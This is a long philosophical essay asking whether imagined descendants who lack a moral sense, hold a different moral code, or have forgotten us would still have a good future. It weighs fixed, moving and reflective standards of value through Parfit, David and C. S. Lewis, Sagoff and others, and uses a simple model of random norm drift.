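# Would descendants who lacked our moral sense, or had forgotten us, still be good by our standards?

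## The question and three imagined peoples

Most people who think about the far future want more from it than survival. They hope their descendants will be good people and will know something of those who came before them. Philosophers have not agreed on whether a future without these things would still be good, partly because this involves several separate questions. Answering them draws on the theory of well-being (what makes a life go well for the person living it), the wider theory of value, and the history of moral change.

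Descendants here are whoever inherits the world from people now living, whether by birth, culture or design. A moral sense is the capacity to judge conduct right or wrong and to feel moved by that judgement. A moral code is a particular set of such judgements, so a Roman magistrate and a Quaker could both have a moral sense yet disagree about many moral questions. Cultural memory is a people's shared knowledge of its predecessors and of what they did and valued. A future is good by present standards if it fits the values of people now living, though philosophers dispute whether our values or the descendants' own are the right standard.

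Later people could lose the moral sense altogether, or keep it and arrive at a different code. They could also forget us. Danaher, in *Axiological Futurism*, a call for the systematic study of how values may change, lists three ways a set of values can shift: people widen or narrow the circle of beings who count, they add or remove goods, or they rank the same goods differently. All three are changes from one code to another, and none involves losing the moral sense or requires anyone to forget anything. A people may therefore have our code, another code or no code, and in each case may remember us or not, which makes six combinations.

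Three imagined peoples, each of whom differs from us in one main respect, help to keep the cases apart.

The contented people live in small towns along a coast. They are healthy, they like one another, and they have had no war and no murder in ten thousand years. They are peaceful by temperament. They are slow to anger, and they share food because a hungry neighbour makes them uncomfortable. They have kept our histories and enjoy reading them, but they do not understand what the trials and apologies in them are for. If a woman takes her neighbour's boat and he misses a week's fishing, he is annoyed for a while, but neither of them thinks she has wronged him.

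The people of another morality have a council that gives every fifteen-year-old a trade and a spouse. They think a person who insists on choosing her own life takes something from everyone else, as a thief does. They feel guilt, admire sacrifice, argue over hard cases in public and sometimes reform their law. When a daughter refuses her assignment, her family shuns her until she dies, though they grieve as they do it. They have studied us closely and regard our freedom of choice as organised greed. They are about as happy as we are.

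The forgetful people keep their promises, punish cruelty and look after strangers, and they would agree with us on nearly every moral question. They believe that history began nine hundred years ago, when their oldest city was founded, because a catastrophe destroyed every earlier record. They think it is obvious that nobody may own another person, and they don't know that anyone ever had to fight for that. None of their festivals or tombs refers to us, and they never thank us.

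Novelists imagined peoples like these early on. H. G. Wells's Eloi, the small, playful fruit-eaters of the year 802,701, resemble the contented people, except that they don't try to help when one of them is drowning. In Huxley's *Brave New World*, the rulers of the World State condition citizens until they cannot help doing what they ought, and teach them no history. Stapledon (1930), in *Last and First Men*, followed a long succession of human species and warned that many of our dearest ideals would seem "puerile to more developed minds".

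These books make poor test cases because their societies differ from ours in so many ways. A reader who recoils from the World State may be recoiling from the drugs, the conditioning, the missing history or the absence of anything noble to do, and it is hard to tell which.

### Kinds of value

Someone might regret the loss of the moral sense for either of two reasons. Morality is useful, since it restrains cruelty and lets people rely on one another's word. It may also be good that people are moral, whatever comes of it. Philosophers call the first kind of value instrumental (or extrinsic) and the second intrinsic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference by asking why it is good to help people in need. One answer is that it is good for them to have what they need, perhaps because it brings them pleasure. If we then ask why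 pleasure is good, and keep asking, we eventually reach something we can only say is good in itself. That thing has intrinsic value, and the earlier things in the chain derive their value from it.

If the moral sense has only instrumental value, the contented people are missing very little, because they already have the peace that morality is supposed to secure. That peace might be fragile, and a flood or famine that called for real sacrifice might undo them, but this is a fair worry only about their safety. Similarly, if remembering the past matters only for its lessons, a people who have learned those lessons some other way don't need to remember it.

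The philosopher G. E. Moore proposed testing whether a thing has intrinsic value by imagining it existing in complete isolation and asking whether its existence would be good. He argued against hedonists, who think that only pleasure is good in itself, by comparing whole worlds. Hedonists must prefer a world of pure pleasure, with no knowledge, love, enjoyment of beauty or moral qualities, to a world that has all of these and slightly less pleasure. Many people will agree with Moore that this is absurd, but we can learn little about the contented people from his comparison, because he removes four things together. Someone might share his reaction solely because love is missing, and the contented people have love, as well as beauty and a good library.

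Memory fits the isolation test badly for another reason. Being remembered is a relation between later people and us, and nothing that exists alone can stand in that relation. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) distinguishes value that depends only on a thing's internal properties from value that a thing has as an end, for its own sake. Moral philosophers traditionally took these to be the same. If a thing can have the second kind of value without the first, remembrance could matter for its own sake even though it is a relation.

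Danaher divides moral theories into an account of what is good or bad and an account of what is right or wrong. He pairs the first with moral patients, who can be benefited or harmed, and the second with moral agents, who can act rightly or wrongly. People usually think of young children as patients but not agents. The contented people would be a whole society like this. Their lives can go well or badly, and we might have duties towards them, but they would have none towards each other or towards us.

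Danaher thinks we must know what is good before we can work out what to do, but grants that philosophers in Kant's tradition may reverse the order. Even on Danaher's view, knowing what is good is not enough to work out what to do. We might conclude that people with a different morality live in a worse world than ours and still doubt that we have any right to decide their values for them.

### What makes a life go well

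Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, sorted theories of well-being into three families, and the sorting has become standard.

Hedonists hold that the best life for someone is the happiest. The usual objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person any experiences she liked for the rest of her life while she believed they were real. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, and conclude that more than experience matters. This objection doesn't apply to the contented people, because their friends and the sea are real. A hedonist also doesn't always have to prefer calm to trouble. Parfit describes a version of hedonism in which the better of two experiences is the one the person prefers. He cites Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric. On this version, a troubled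 conscience could be better than an easy mind, but only for someone who preferred it, and the contented people don't.

Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when the person gets what she wants, so much depends on which wants count. Parfit imagines a drug that gives no pleasure but creates an intense craving every morning, which the addict can always satisfy at once. If we simply add up satisfied desires, the addiction is a benefit. Parfit thought this implausible and instead gave weight to what people want for their lives as a whole. The contented people always get the simple things they want, but on Parfit's view this is weaker evidence than it seems that their lives go well. We would need to know which sort of life they would prefer overall, and they are poorly equipped to judge that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes a similar case, an orphan monk who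 chooses to stay in the monastery because he has no conception of life as a cook or a gardener.

Parfit's remedy is to consult the preferences a person would have had in each of the lives open to her. A contented woman is glad of the life she has. If she had grown up with a conscience, she would probably have been glad of that life too. Parfit would let the stronger preference decide, but it is unclear which that would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry takes a stricter view, on which only actual desires count. Giving someone a thing she doesn't want then does her no good, even if she would want it were she better informed. If that is right, giving the contented people a moral sense would not benefit them.

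Objective list theorists hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's sample list includes knowledge, the use of reason, developing one's talents, raising children well, awareness of real beauty and, most relevant here, being morally good. On this view, the contented people plainly lack something. Critics call such lists élitist because they imply that people are missing goods they don't want. Some list theorists answer with a hybrid account, in which an item benefits a person only if she also enjoys or wants it, but then the contented people are again missing nothing. Others explain the items on the list as things that perfect human nature, but our descendants may not have that nature.

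| Account of well-being | The contented people | The people of another morality | The forgetful people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Very good lives | About as good as ours, but worse for anyone whose family shuns her | About as good as ours |
| Satisfied desire | Good, unless they would have wanted a life with a conscience more | Good for those who want what the council gives them, bad for those who refuse | Good, though any wish to know their true origins goes unmet |
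| A list of goods | Friendship, beauty and knowledge, but no moral goodness | Little liberty, and moral goodness only if sincerity is enough for it | Nearly everything, with a large gap in their knowledge |

These are first impressions, and they concern only how the lives go for the people who live them. In the last column, the forgetful people don't lose very much on any of the accounts, so anyone who thinks it terrible to be forgotten must have some other loss in mind.

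One possible loss is to us. Parfit discusses a desire theory that counts only desires about one's own life. On this theory, if I wish a stranger well and he recovers without my hearing of it, my life is no better. But if I try to be a good parent and my mistakes ruin my children's lives, my life has gone worse in a way that I cared about. Parfit argues that this holds even if I never find out or the ruin comes after my death. By the same reasoning, a reformer who worked to pass on a sense of justice has succeeded among the forgetful people, although they have never heard of her, while a man who worked to make his name last has failed. A hedonist would say that neither gains or loses anything, since both are dead.

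### Better, but for whom?

The other candidate is a loss that no one in particular suffers. The well-being entry describes a world containing only a beautiful Vermeer, with no one to look at it. If that world has any value, it is not value for someone, because the painting's serenity is not good for the painting. The entry on intrinsic value draws a similar distinction with a villain named John, whose good health is good for him but may still be a bad thing.

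If the contented people acquired a moral sense, they would gain guilt and indignation along with kindness on principle, and no one's life might go any better. William Frankena included morally good dispositions in his long list of things valuable in themselves, so someone who agrees with him could say the world would still be better. Welfarists would disagree, because they hold that well-being is the only thing that ultimately matters. Their view is attractive here because it is hard to name anyone who misses out when these people lack a moral sense. But welfarists have trouble explaining, for instance, why it could be right to punish a wrongdoer who deserves it when the punishment helps no one.

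Different histories lead to different people being born, so the contented people would probably not have existed in the other history. That means they are probably not worse off than they would otherwise have been. A welfarist can still compare how well lives go in the two futures, but they would be the lives of different people.

### Why the answer matters now

People who work to protect the long-term future have to decide what they are protecting. If the contented people's world is about as good as any, the main task is to prevent extinction and lasting misery, and it matters little what later people believe about right and wrong. If that world lacks something important, protecting the future also means thinking about which values later people will hold and how they will acquire them. Memory raises a similar but smaller choice about how much effort to put into records that will outlast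 us.

Danaher observes that studies of catastrophic risk often predict great changes in technology but hardly any in values. Yet few people would want just any future. Danaher cites Samuel Scheffler's argument that our own lives would be poorer if no human future followed them, and adds that a future of nothing but immense suffering would not be worth having. The contented people are a harder case because they do not suffer.

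## Whose standards measure the future, ours or theirs

In a society whose morality differs from ours, a council assigns marriages, and the people approve of them. Most of the couples grow fond of each other, which the elders take as proof that the law is wise. We would call it forced marriage. Whether a future like theirs is good seems to depend on whose values we use to judge it. That choice is harder than it looks, partly because neither "ours" nor "theirs" refers to one definite set of values.

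### Three standards

In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, the philosopher David Lewis (2009) defined a value, roughly, as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He treated this as an outline that still needed to specify, among other things, what valuing is, which conditions are ideal, and who "we" are.

On his account, to value something is to want to want it. A smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes he didn't crave them does not value smoking. Conditions are ideal when we imagine the thing as fully and vividly as we can. What people are disposed to value may therefore differ from what they think they value. A man who has always dreamed of living alone on an island might lose the wish if he could vividly imagine winter there.

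As for "we", David Lewis thought that someone who calls a thing a value makes several claims at once and waits to see which hold up. She hopes that all human beings would value it. Failing that, perhaps everyone nowadays would, or she and the person she is talking to, or at least she herself. The word "nowadays" matters for judging the future because dispositions change. Unless we specify a time, "we" could mean people now living or whoever is alive at the time in question.

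David Lewis also asked whether seasickness and petty sleaze would have been values if we had been disposed to value them. We can answer that they would not, by tying the definition of value to the dispositions we actually have, so that seasickness stays worthless however we might have felt about it. Lewis did not think this removed the worry, because people who loved seasickness could tie the definition to their own dispositions in the same way. Later generations can also do this, so if we judge their world by our dispositions, they can use their own to judge ours.

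Three ways of settling whose dispositions count will matter from here on:

- By the fixed standard, a future is good if and only if we, with the dispositions we have now, would value it.
- By the moving standard, a future is good if and only if the people living in it, with the dispositions they have then, would value it.
- By the reflective standard, a future is good if and only if we would value it after learning more and thinking longer than we have.

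The fixed and reflective standards both start from our dispositions, but only the reflective one lets them change. Someone who finds it repugnant that two men should marry might picture such a marriage vividly and still recoil. Ten years later, after some arguments and a few dinners with two married men, he may no longer object. Under the fixed standard, we judge by the dispositions he has now, and under the reflective standard, by the ones he would have after those ten years. We could correct a moving standard in the same way, by asking what later people would value if they learned more and thought longer.

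By the fixed standard, the council's marriages are bad, because however vividly we imagine the fond couples, we also have to imagine the daughter who refuses. By the moving standard they are good, since the people who live under the law would value it even with her in mind. The reflective standard gives no obvious verdict. We might learn that couples matched in this way are happier than couples who chose each other, and that much of our horror came from forced marriages in which the husband held all the power. We might also conclude, however much we learned, that the daughter's refusal should have counted even if such marriages turn out well. The second result seems likelier, but that is a prediction about our own minds and could be wrong.

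Anyone who applies these standards must also decide what to do when members of a society disagree. The daughter belongs to her society as much as the councillors do, and people now living disagree about marriage too. *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (Egan 2012) describes this as a recurring problem for theories that define values by our responses, because we may not all respond alike. There may be very few values if a value must attract everyone, but if a majority is enough, the councillors can outvote the daughter under the moving standard on whether her own marriage is good.

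None of these standards by itself settles what anyone ought to do. Michael Smith (1989), in the same symposium as David Lewis, pointed out that a theory of value in general is not a theory of right action, though a theory of right action may draw on it.

Moral relativism alone doesn't tell us to use a later community's values in place of our own, though it may seem to favour that moving standard. *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, by the philosopher David Velleman, explains relativism by comparing "wrong" with "tall". A person can be tall for one people and short for another, and it makes no sense to ask whether he is tall without saying for whom. For a relativist, an action is likewise wrong only for the members of some community. But a builder who accepts that tallness is relative still has to choose a height for the door, and someone deciding what sort of world to leave behind still has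 to choose which values to use.

### Approval that somebody made

A society can still fail the moving standard. If councillors took bribes for the best matches, their society would be doing badly by its own values. The problem is that a society can also meet the standard by changing its values instead of its practices.

Suppose that in the council's first century nearly everybody hated the assigned marriages. Life under the law was then bad by the moving standard. Instead of repealing the law, the council took over the schools, taught children songs about the happiness of assigned couples, and removed every story in which anyone chose for herself. Two generations later, people warmly approved of the marriages. The law was the same, and families still shunned the few who refused, but the society had gone from bad to good by the moving standard.

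Environmental philosophers argued about a milder version of this question in the 1970s. Los Angeles County had put plastic trees along a strip of road where the soil was too shallow for real ones. In a 1973 article in *Science*, Martin Krieger guessed that there was very little wrong with plastic trees. He argued that people learn to want rare landscapes, partly from advertising, so a society could deliberately teach them to want landscapes that are cheap to supply.

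In *On Preserving the Natural Environment*, Sagoff (1974) thought Krieger had unintentionally reduced the usual case for conservation to absurdity. Conservationists had praised trees for freshening the air, hiding rubbish dumps and raising house prices. If those are the reasons to keep trees, a good enough substitute will do. Sagoff's example was a man in Oklahoma City who spent $7,000 replacing his lawn with artificial turf and shrubs. His neighbours thought he was crazy until a drought killed their lawns.

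Sagoff held that appealing to the pleasure of real trees doesn't help, because pleasure can't justify what we do. People enjoy flattery, and crowds used to enjoy public hangings. He thought the activity has to justify the pleasure. Approval could work the same way, so that the grandchildren's approval of assigned marriage counts in its favour only if the marriages deserve it, which was the point in dispute. Sagoff's examples are a little too convenient, though, because hangings have victims, as does the council's law, and it's hard to find a victim when the trees are plastic.

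The political philosopher Brian Barry imagined later people walking on astroturf among plastic trees while electronic birds sang. If they did not miss the real things, he wrote, "something horrible would have happened to human beings". Clark (2020) observes that politicians talk about the future in a similar way, and quotes Barack Obama on the kind of America he wanted to pass on. Barry and Obama were both using the fixed standard, since the people on the astroturf are content with what they have.

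Zwarthoed, in *Should Future Generations be content with Plastic Trees and Singing Electronic Birds?*, adds details to Barry's story to rule out other explanations for our unease. In this version, past generations have wiped out all plants and animals. Machines now do everything for human survival that living things once did, and people are at least as comfortable as the Western middle class is today, and just as satisfied. Some psychologists believe that humans have an inborn attraction to living things, in which case these people would feel the loss. Zwarthoed replies that the evidence so far better supports an inborn fear of nature, and that culture and education shape how much people like nature.

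Barry considered whether we should leave later people the chance to live a good life as we conceive it, but saw two objections. We don't agree on what a good life is, and even if we did, it would be presumptuous and unfair to choose for them. He preferred to keep their options open, so that they could live well by their own standards. He admitted that this idea needed more work, and Zwarthoed shows that it needs a great deal.

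Measuring freedom by counting options gives odd results. People who have lost the golden-cheeked warbler and gained a vaccine against colds have as many options as before. Choosing whether to brush one's teeth before or after a shower counts as much as choosing a religion. The economist Amartya Sen noted that someone whose three options are bad, terrible and disastrously terrible would have as much freedom as someone whose three are good, excellent and incomparably excellent.

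Alternatively, we might value a set of options by the one people like best. Then people who have learned to love plastic trees lose nothing by having only plastic trees, and we are again judging by whether preferences are satisfied. Our uncertainty about what later people will prefer is a weak reason to leave them plenty of options, because their preferences will form around whatever we leave them.

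Zwarthoed herself argues that it matters how people come by their preferences. She uses Joseph Raz's idea of autonomy, which means being to some degree the author of one's own life. Autonomy requires the mental capacity to form plans, freedom from coercion and manipulation, and an adequate range of options. Raz illustrated inadequate ranges with a man trapped in a pit, who has enough food but only trivial choices, and a woman on an island with a dangerous beast, who can think of nothing but staying alive. The options must also be varied enough to let people exercise the capacities that humans have a drive to use, such as moving, imagining, feeling affection and thinking.

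Zwarthoed grants that gymnasiums, computer games and mathematics exercise most of the capacities on the list, so it is not obvious that developing them requires trees. She therefore argues that people should be able to develop their capacities fully if they wish, and that nature makes a special contribution to this. In one experiment she cites, students proofread better after time in a nature reserve than after being in a city or relaxing indoors. But an artificial landscape might refresh them equally well. Such studies also compare people who see more nature with people who see less, and nobody has studied people who live in a world without any.

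Her argument works better against the council than against plastic trees. The council manipulated children and removed their alternatives, so we can discount the approval that resulted without any evidence about proofreading. But then we are no longer using the moving standard, because we are deciding which of the grandchildren's values count by appealing to autonomy, which matters to us but not to them.

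A defender of the moving standard might reply that we should consult what the grandchildren would value after learning how the council had shaped them. Some might turn against the law, and others might be grateful. People who find out that their parents deliberately taught them to be kind don't usually give up kindness, so learning that a value was instilled on purpose isn't enough to discredit it. But if the schooling went deep enough, it will also have shaped how the grandchildren reflect.

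Sagoff later gave a different explanation of what is wrong with such futures. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), he conceded that people raised in a junkyard might like it, and called that outcome tragic. He argued that we should leave an environment that fits ideals we know to be good, and that we owe this to the ideals themselves, not necessarily to the people who will live there. This explanation has the advantage of not needing a victim. But owing something to an ideal is puzzling, because an ideal can't be harmed or benefited, and it can't release us from a debt.

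We can make sense of this by looking at what it means to hold an ideal. A woman who loves wild forests wants them to exist, and she would not think that a pill that stopped everyone caring about them would save them. So she has reason to reject Krieger's solution even if no one would ever complain. But this doesn't assure her that her ideals are good. Sagoff wrote of ideals we *know* to be good, but the councillors would say the same of theirs, as our ancestors would have said of ideals we have since dropped.

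### The Russian nobleman

A person's earlier and later values can also conflict. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless he revokes it with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should regard the man who remains as a corrupted later self. In middle age he changes his mind and asks her to let him keep the land.

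Many readers feel that she should keep her promise. They may feel this only because they like the young man's politics, so their reaction may not support letting earlier values govern later ones. Suppose the young man had been a harsh landlord who made his wife promise never to let him free his serfs, and the older man had come to see them as his equals. Few would want her to keep that promise. In both versions we side with the more generous self, so we are judging both selves by our own standard.

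Elsewhere in the book, Parfit distinguishes desires that are conditional on their own persistence from desires that aren't. If I want to swim this evening, I want to do so only if I still feel like it when evening comes. But the young Russian wants the peasants to have the land whether or not he goes on wanting this. Most of our moral hopes for the future are like his. We hope, for example, that people will be free from slavery even if they no longer object to it.

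Even so, an unconditional wish may lose its claim once the person has given it up. Krister Bykvist's *The Moral Relevance of Past Preferences* takes up this problem, which arises above all for those who think we should satisfy people's preferences, because they have to say whether lost preferences still count. Ordinarily we think nobody owes a man of fifty the locomotive he longed for at six, yet many people would carry out a dead friend's wishes about her funeral. This may be because the man is there to object and the friend isn't. If so, our wishes might have some weight when later people are indifferent, and much less when they want something else.

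Later preferences alone can't guide a choice when they depend on what is chosen. In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Bykvist imagines someone who will wish she were single if she marries, and will wish she were married if she stays single. We can also imagine someone who would be glad of either choice. Neither person can decide by finding out what she will want. People who shape the institutions of a later age face much the same problem, because their descendants may approve of whichever arrangement they inherit, whether that is a council or free choice.

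The comparison between a life and a series of generations fails on the question of authority. The Russian is giving away his own inheritance, and most of us think a person may bind himself in ways he couldn't bind a stranger. Later generations are strangers to us in this sense. The Russian can't easily avoid this objection by saying that his older self will be somebody else, because then he would be giving away somebody else's land.

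The cases also differ in what the later party knows. At fifty, the Russian can remember why he was a socialist, so he has some chance of telling whether he has since learned something or only grown attached to his house. A generation that grew up under the council has no such memory, and the forgetful people have no record of us. The young man's document binds only his property, but people who control how a later generation grows up can affect whether anyone will want to object.

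### Golding's moral community

Martin Golding argued in *Obligations to Future Generations* (1972) that if later people do not share our values, we might owe them nothing. He thought people have claims on us because they belong to our moral community. Those who will live centuries from now can't join it by making agreements with us or returning favours. They belong to it only if their conception of the good life is enough like ours for us to recognise what is good for them as good.

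Gaba's *Environmental Ethics and Our Moral Relationship to Future Generations* quotes Golding's view that our idea of the good life is more likely to be relevant to generations nearer to us. It follows that our obligations weaken with distance. Golding even suggested that any obligation we have to the remote future might be an obligation not to plan for it.

Forrester (2016), in *The problem of the future in postwar Anglo-American political philosophy*, explains why tying obligation to community found little favour. Philosophers at the start of the decade had mostly thought about the near future. Environmental problems then led them to consider much longer periods, and a theory based on community seemed to leave out people in the distant future. Barry complained that on such views we have obligations only to those who will live in ways we approve of.

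In a footnote to *Justice and Future Generations*, Hubin (1976) objected that Golding's account led to "an odd and undesirable form of relativism". Hubin did not elaborate, but the oddity may be that our obligations would change with our values. If we became crueller, we would begin to owe something to cruel descendants and stop owing anything to kind ones.

Hubin himself gives Golding a partial defence by distinguishing duties owed *to* people from duties *regarding* them. We should interpret dead authors fairly, for instance, but Hubin doubts that we literally owe this to them. Similarly, someone could accept that we owe nothing to people with a different morality and still think it wrong to poison their rivers.

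Hubin's own theory is partly open to the charge he brings against Golding, because it makes our duties depend on our affections, much as Golding's makes them depend on our agreement. Hubin builds on John Rawls's idea that principles of justice are those people would agree to without knowing their own place in society. He argues that such people would provide for the next generation because they know that parents generally feel their children's well-being to be part of their own. He accepts that if nobody cared about the next generation, there would be no duty of justice regarding it.

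Partridge's survey *Future Generations* (2001) describes a more inclusive version of the moral community, proposed by Avner de-Shalit. What de-Shalit calls moral similarity requires only that people share a framework for argument, even if they disagree. Americans, for example, have argued over their constitution since 1787 and amended it from time to time. The framework also changes, though slowly, so sufficiently remote generations may still fall outside it.

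The people of another morality have a fair claim to belong on de-Shalit's terms, since they argue about their own code and about ours. The contented people could not take part in such arguments, although their way of life would offend us far less. Partridge says we can know future people will be moral agents, able to act on principle, and the contented people would prove him wrong. But he also says future people will have bodies that need a working ecosystem, and this is true of the contented people too, whose children would get as sick from bad water as ours do.

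Golding's limit is therefore much more plausible for some duties than for others. If we don't know what later people will consider a good life, we may be wise not to design one for them. But we don't need to share their view of marriage to know that they will need clean water. Partridge similarly recommends preventing evils ahead of promoting goods, because the causes of misery are easier to identify than the sources of happiness.

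### Reasons to defer, and a warning

There are two good reasons to let later people's judgement count for more than ours. The first is that they may know more than we do. A Victorian who stored whale oil for us would have wasted his effort, and he could not have guessed that we would need germanium, Partridge's example of our ignorance about future needs. We may be equally mistaken about what is worth having. The second reason is that the lives in question are theirs. A grandmother who leaves her house to her grandson on condition that he becomes a dentist has overstepped, even if she is right that he would be good at it.

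Later people's greater knowledge is a reason to defer to their values only where they changed those values because they had learned something. The forgetful people live after us but know much less about slavery than we do. People whose schools had removed every contrary story would also be poor guides, however late they lived. Even when later people are no wiser than we are, we have a reason to defer to them because their lives are their own. But that reason mostly supports leaving them free to choose, and is less useful for deciding what to teach them before they can.

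Gaba concludes that we should judge by our own vision of how future people ought to live. Predicting the preferences of an endless series of generations seems hopeless to him, especially since our own actions will alter those preferences. He treats concern for the future as an expression of our virtue of benevolence, and accepts that this benevolence may be the only limit on the choices we make for later people.

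In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the novelist and critic C. S. Lewis warned about the power to shape later generations. Every generation has some power over the next, he observed, but the next usually resists by rebelling against its parents and altering what it inherits. He then imagined an age that could use eugenics and scientific education to make its descendants whatever it pleased. Everyone born afterwards would be weaker, because although they might have wonderful machines, their ancestors would already have decided how they would use them. In practice a small group would hold this power, and Lewis called its members the Conditioners.

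He thought teaching children values was different from conditioning them. He compared the older sort of education to grown birds teaching young birds to fly, and conditioning to a poultry-keeper making birds one way or another for purposes the birds know nothing about. The teachers he admired passed on a morality that bound them as much as their pupils, while the Conditioners would not be bound by the one they produced.

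In *The Abolition of Man*, C. S. Lewis argued that the Conditioners, the people who would shape later generations' values, would have no reason to prefer one kind of descendant to another once they had stepped outside traditional morality, and would obey their strongest impulses. This is the weakest part of the book, because a person can believe, as the philosopher David Lewis did, that values depend on human dispositions without losing those dispositions. C. S. Lewis's warning about power doesn't depend on this argument, since even kind and conscientious Conditioners would be settling everybody else's values permanently.

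The warning counts heavily against the moving standard, because the Conditioners' descendants would approve of the result. It also applies to anyone too eager to make the future meet a fixed standard. Suppose we could condition all later people to share our values, so that they were honest, gentle and horrified by assigned marriage, and could never think otherwise. Their world would match ours except that they would lack the freedom to reconsider. Whether we should call it good depends on whether we now value that freedom.

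A fixed standard can leave later people a good deal of room to live differently from us. Most of us want people to enjoy themselves in their own way, so a future full of music we would find unbearable could be very good by our standards. We also value people making their own choices, including some bad ones. A future can therefore be better by our standards if its people chose their way of life than if somebody chose it for them.

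We may also want to be corrected where we are wrong. A patient who wants to be healthy can defer to her doctor without changing her aim, and we can likewise treat later people's judgements as evidence if they reached those judgements by learning. Someone who wants her values corrected in this way already has a reason to prefer the reflective standard where it conflicts with her present values. She can also keep her own judgement that a future would be bad and still decide that it is not hers to prevent.

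Partridge's proposal for moral education fits this kind of fixed standard. He would teach the young how to find moral answers and leave the answers to them. The proposal is not neutral, since the council would regard such a school as training in selfishness, but it leaves pupils able to reject what their teachers believed. Hans Jonas, the German-born philosopher of responsibility, would have thought even this too respectful of our successors' wishes, because he put their duties first.

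If all I valued now were that later people should have whatever they value, however they came to value it, my fixed standard would always agree with the moving one. Hardly anyone's values are like that. We would defer to the people of another morality about their music, their festivals and much of their law, but we can't defer to them about the daughter who refuses her assignment, because our reason for respecting their choices is also a reason for respecting hers.

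## What our ancestors would have thought of us

A medieval peasant who walked through a modern city would see men married to men, women giving orders and churches half empty on a Sunday. He would think that something had gone terribly wrong, and most of us think he would be mistaken. Some people conclude that we would be just as mistaken about our descendants, and that we should trust later values even where they shock us. This argument from ancestors has three premises:

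1. Our ancestors would have condemned much of how we live.
2. The changes they would have condemned were mostly good.
3. Future changes in values will be like past ones.

If all three are true, our descendants' departures from our values will probably be good too, including some that would horrify us.

The first premise is hard to deny. Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, adds that the early Christians would probably consider many liberal churches heretical. He also quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thinks the average person of a thousand or even fifty years ago would have called us "hopelessly immoral miscreants". As examples, Goertzel says that he has never gone to church and that his mother is a lesbian.

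The same premise, that each generation would find its distant successors bad, also supports the gloomier conclusion that we would find ours bad. Tomasik expects our descendants to differ from us, in values as well as bodies, as much as we differ from the mammals of fifty million years ago. He imagines one of those mammals noticing that its ancestors' tails had grown steadily longer since the dinosaurs died out. It might have predicted that tails would keep getting longer. He thinks the recent trend towards compassion may be just as temporary.

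Both arguments could be sound, because the optimist relies on what later people think of earlier ones, while the pessimist relies on what earlier people would think of later ones. If the people with another morality came after us, we would be appalled by their council, and they would be glad to have left our greed behind. To justify trusting their judgement over ours, the optimist has to show that they learned something after our time.

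### A hundred norms adrift

Suppose a society has a hundred yes-or-no norms, such as whether one person may own another or whether lending at interest is shameful. Nobody in this society ever learns anything about morality. In each generation, every norm has a 5% chance of flipping, regardless of its merits or whether other norms flip.

Let p(t) be the chance that a norm stands, after t generations, where it stood at the start. It will stand there in the next generation if it is there now and doesn't flip, or if it is on the other side now and does:

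p(t+1) = 0.95 p(t) + 0.05 (1 − p(t)) = 0.05 + 0.9 p(t)

Since p(0) = 1, this gives p(t) = ½(1 + 0.9^t). The gap between p and ½ shrinks by a tenth each generation, so agreement falls quickly at first and then levels off near the 50% we would expect by chance.

| Generations apart | Years apart, at 25 per generation | Norms in common, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 95 |
| 5 | 125 | about 80 |
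| 10 | 250 | 67 |
| 20 | 500 | 56 |

A historian in this society who takes her own norms to be correct will find that people twenty generations ago had 56 of them right, people ten generations ago 67, and her parents' generation 95. This looks to her like steady progress. The figures are the same for future generations, so if she works out what her descendants will believe, she will foresee an equally steady decline. A historian born ten generations later will find the same rise and fall, with the peak moved to her own time, though nobody's norms are any better than anyone else's.

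*Whither Moral Progress?* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the example of a forecaster who charts how much the past differed from the present and sees the difference steadily shrink as the dates approach today. The forecaster concludes that the future will differ from the present even less than the present does.

We would therefore approve of most past changes whether they were progress or drift, so our approval is not by itself evidence for the second premise, though the premise may still be true. Karnofsky's *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time* replies to readers who had called all talk of progress circular. He counts a change as progress when we can endorse it for a good reason, such as better knowledge or reasoning, and not merely because it happened. He expects most readers to agree that the growing acceptance of homosexuality is an example. He doesn't think morality is objective,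 but he cares what he would think of his choices if he had learned and reflected more, which is a version of the reflective standard.

This answers the charge of circularity, but the third premise needs more support. A town's new governor might abolish flogging because he dislikes the noise. That change is good, and we can say so without waiting for later generations to approve. But we have no reason to expect his other dislikes to lead to good changes, and next year he may abolish the school playground because it is noisy too. To predict that changes will keep being good, we need to know what has been causing them.

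### Telling progress from drift

One way to start testing whether norms change by pure drift is to count reversals. In the society of a hundred norms, drift would flip about 64 at least once in twenty generations, and about 26 of those would flip back. If real norms hardly ever flip back, something other than pure drift is changing them.

Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, proposes a fuller version of this test, in which a culture's values can vary on 26 scales from −1 to +1. Suppose the morally correct value for racial equality is +0.8. If societies tend to learn what is right, those near +0.8 should stay near it, and one that starts at −0.6 should climb slowly towards it with some setbacks. If values wander at random, no position should be hard to leave, and trends should run in both directions. In principle, a survey of many cultures over centuries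 or millennia could distinguish these two possibilities.

An anonymous reader of the post pointed out that a random walk with momentum would be harder to detect. Once values happened to move in one direction, they would tend to keep going, and people would mistake the movement for a moral trend. Schwitzgebel had allowed for this by suggesting that we compare cultures, since the values of unconnected cultures should move in different directions even if they have momentum. He also accepts François Kammerer's point that capitalism might be spreading certain values across the world whether or not they are good.

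A shared direction is therefore not enough, so we have to look at how particular changes came about. A change's having followed an argument or a new fact counts in its favour. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, recalls how torturers questioned a suspected witch until she confessed and named others, whom they could then torture to verify their guilt. This procedure would find witches in any village, whether or not anyone there was guilty. People who cared whether the accused were guilty could see this without new values, and it gave them a reason to abandon the procedure.

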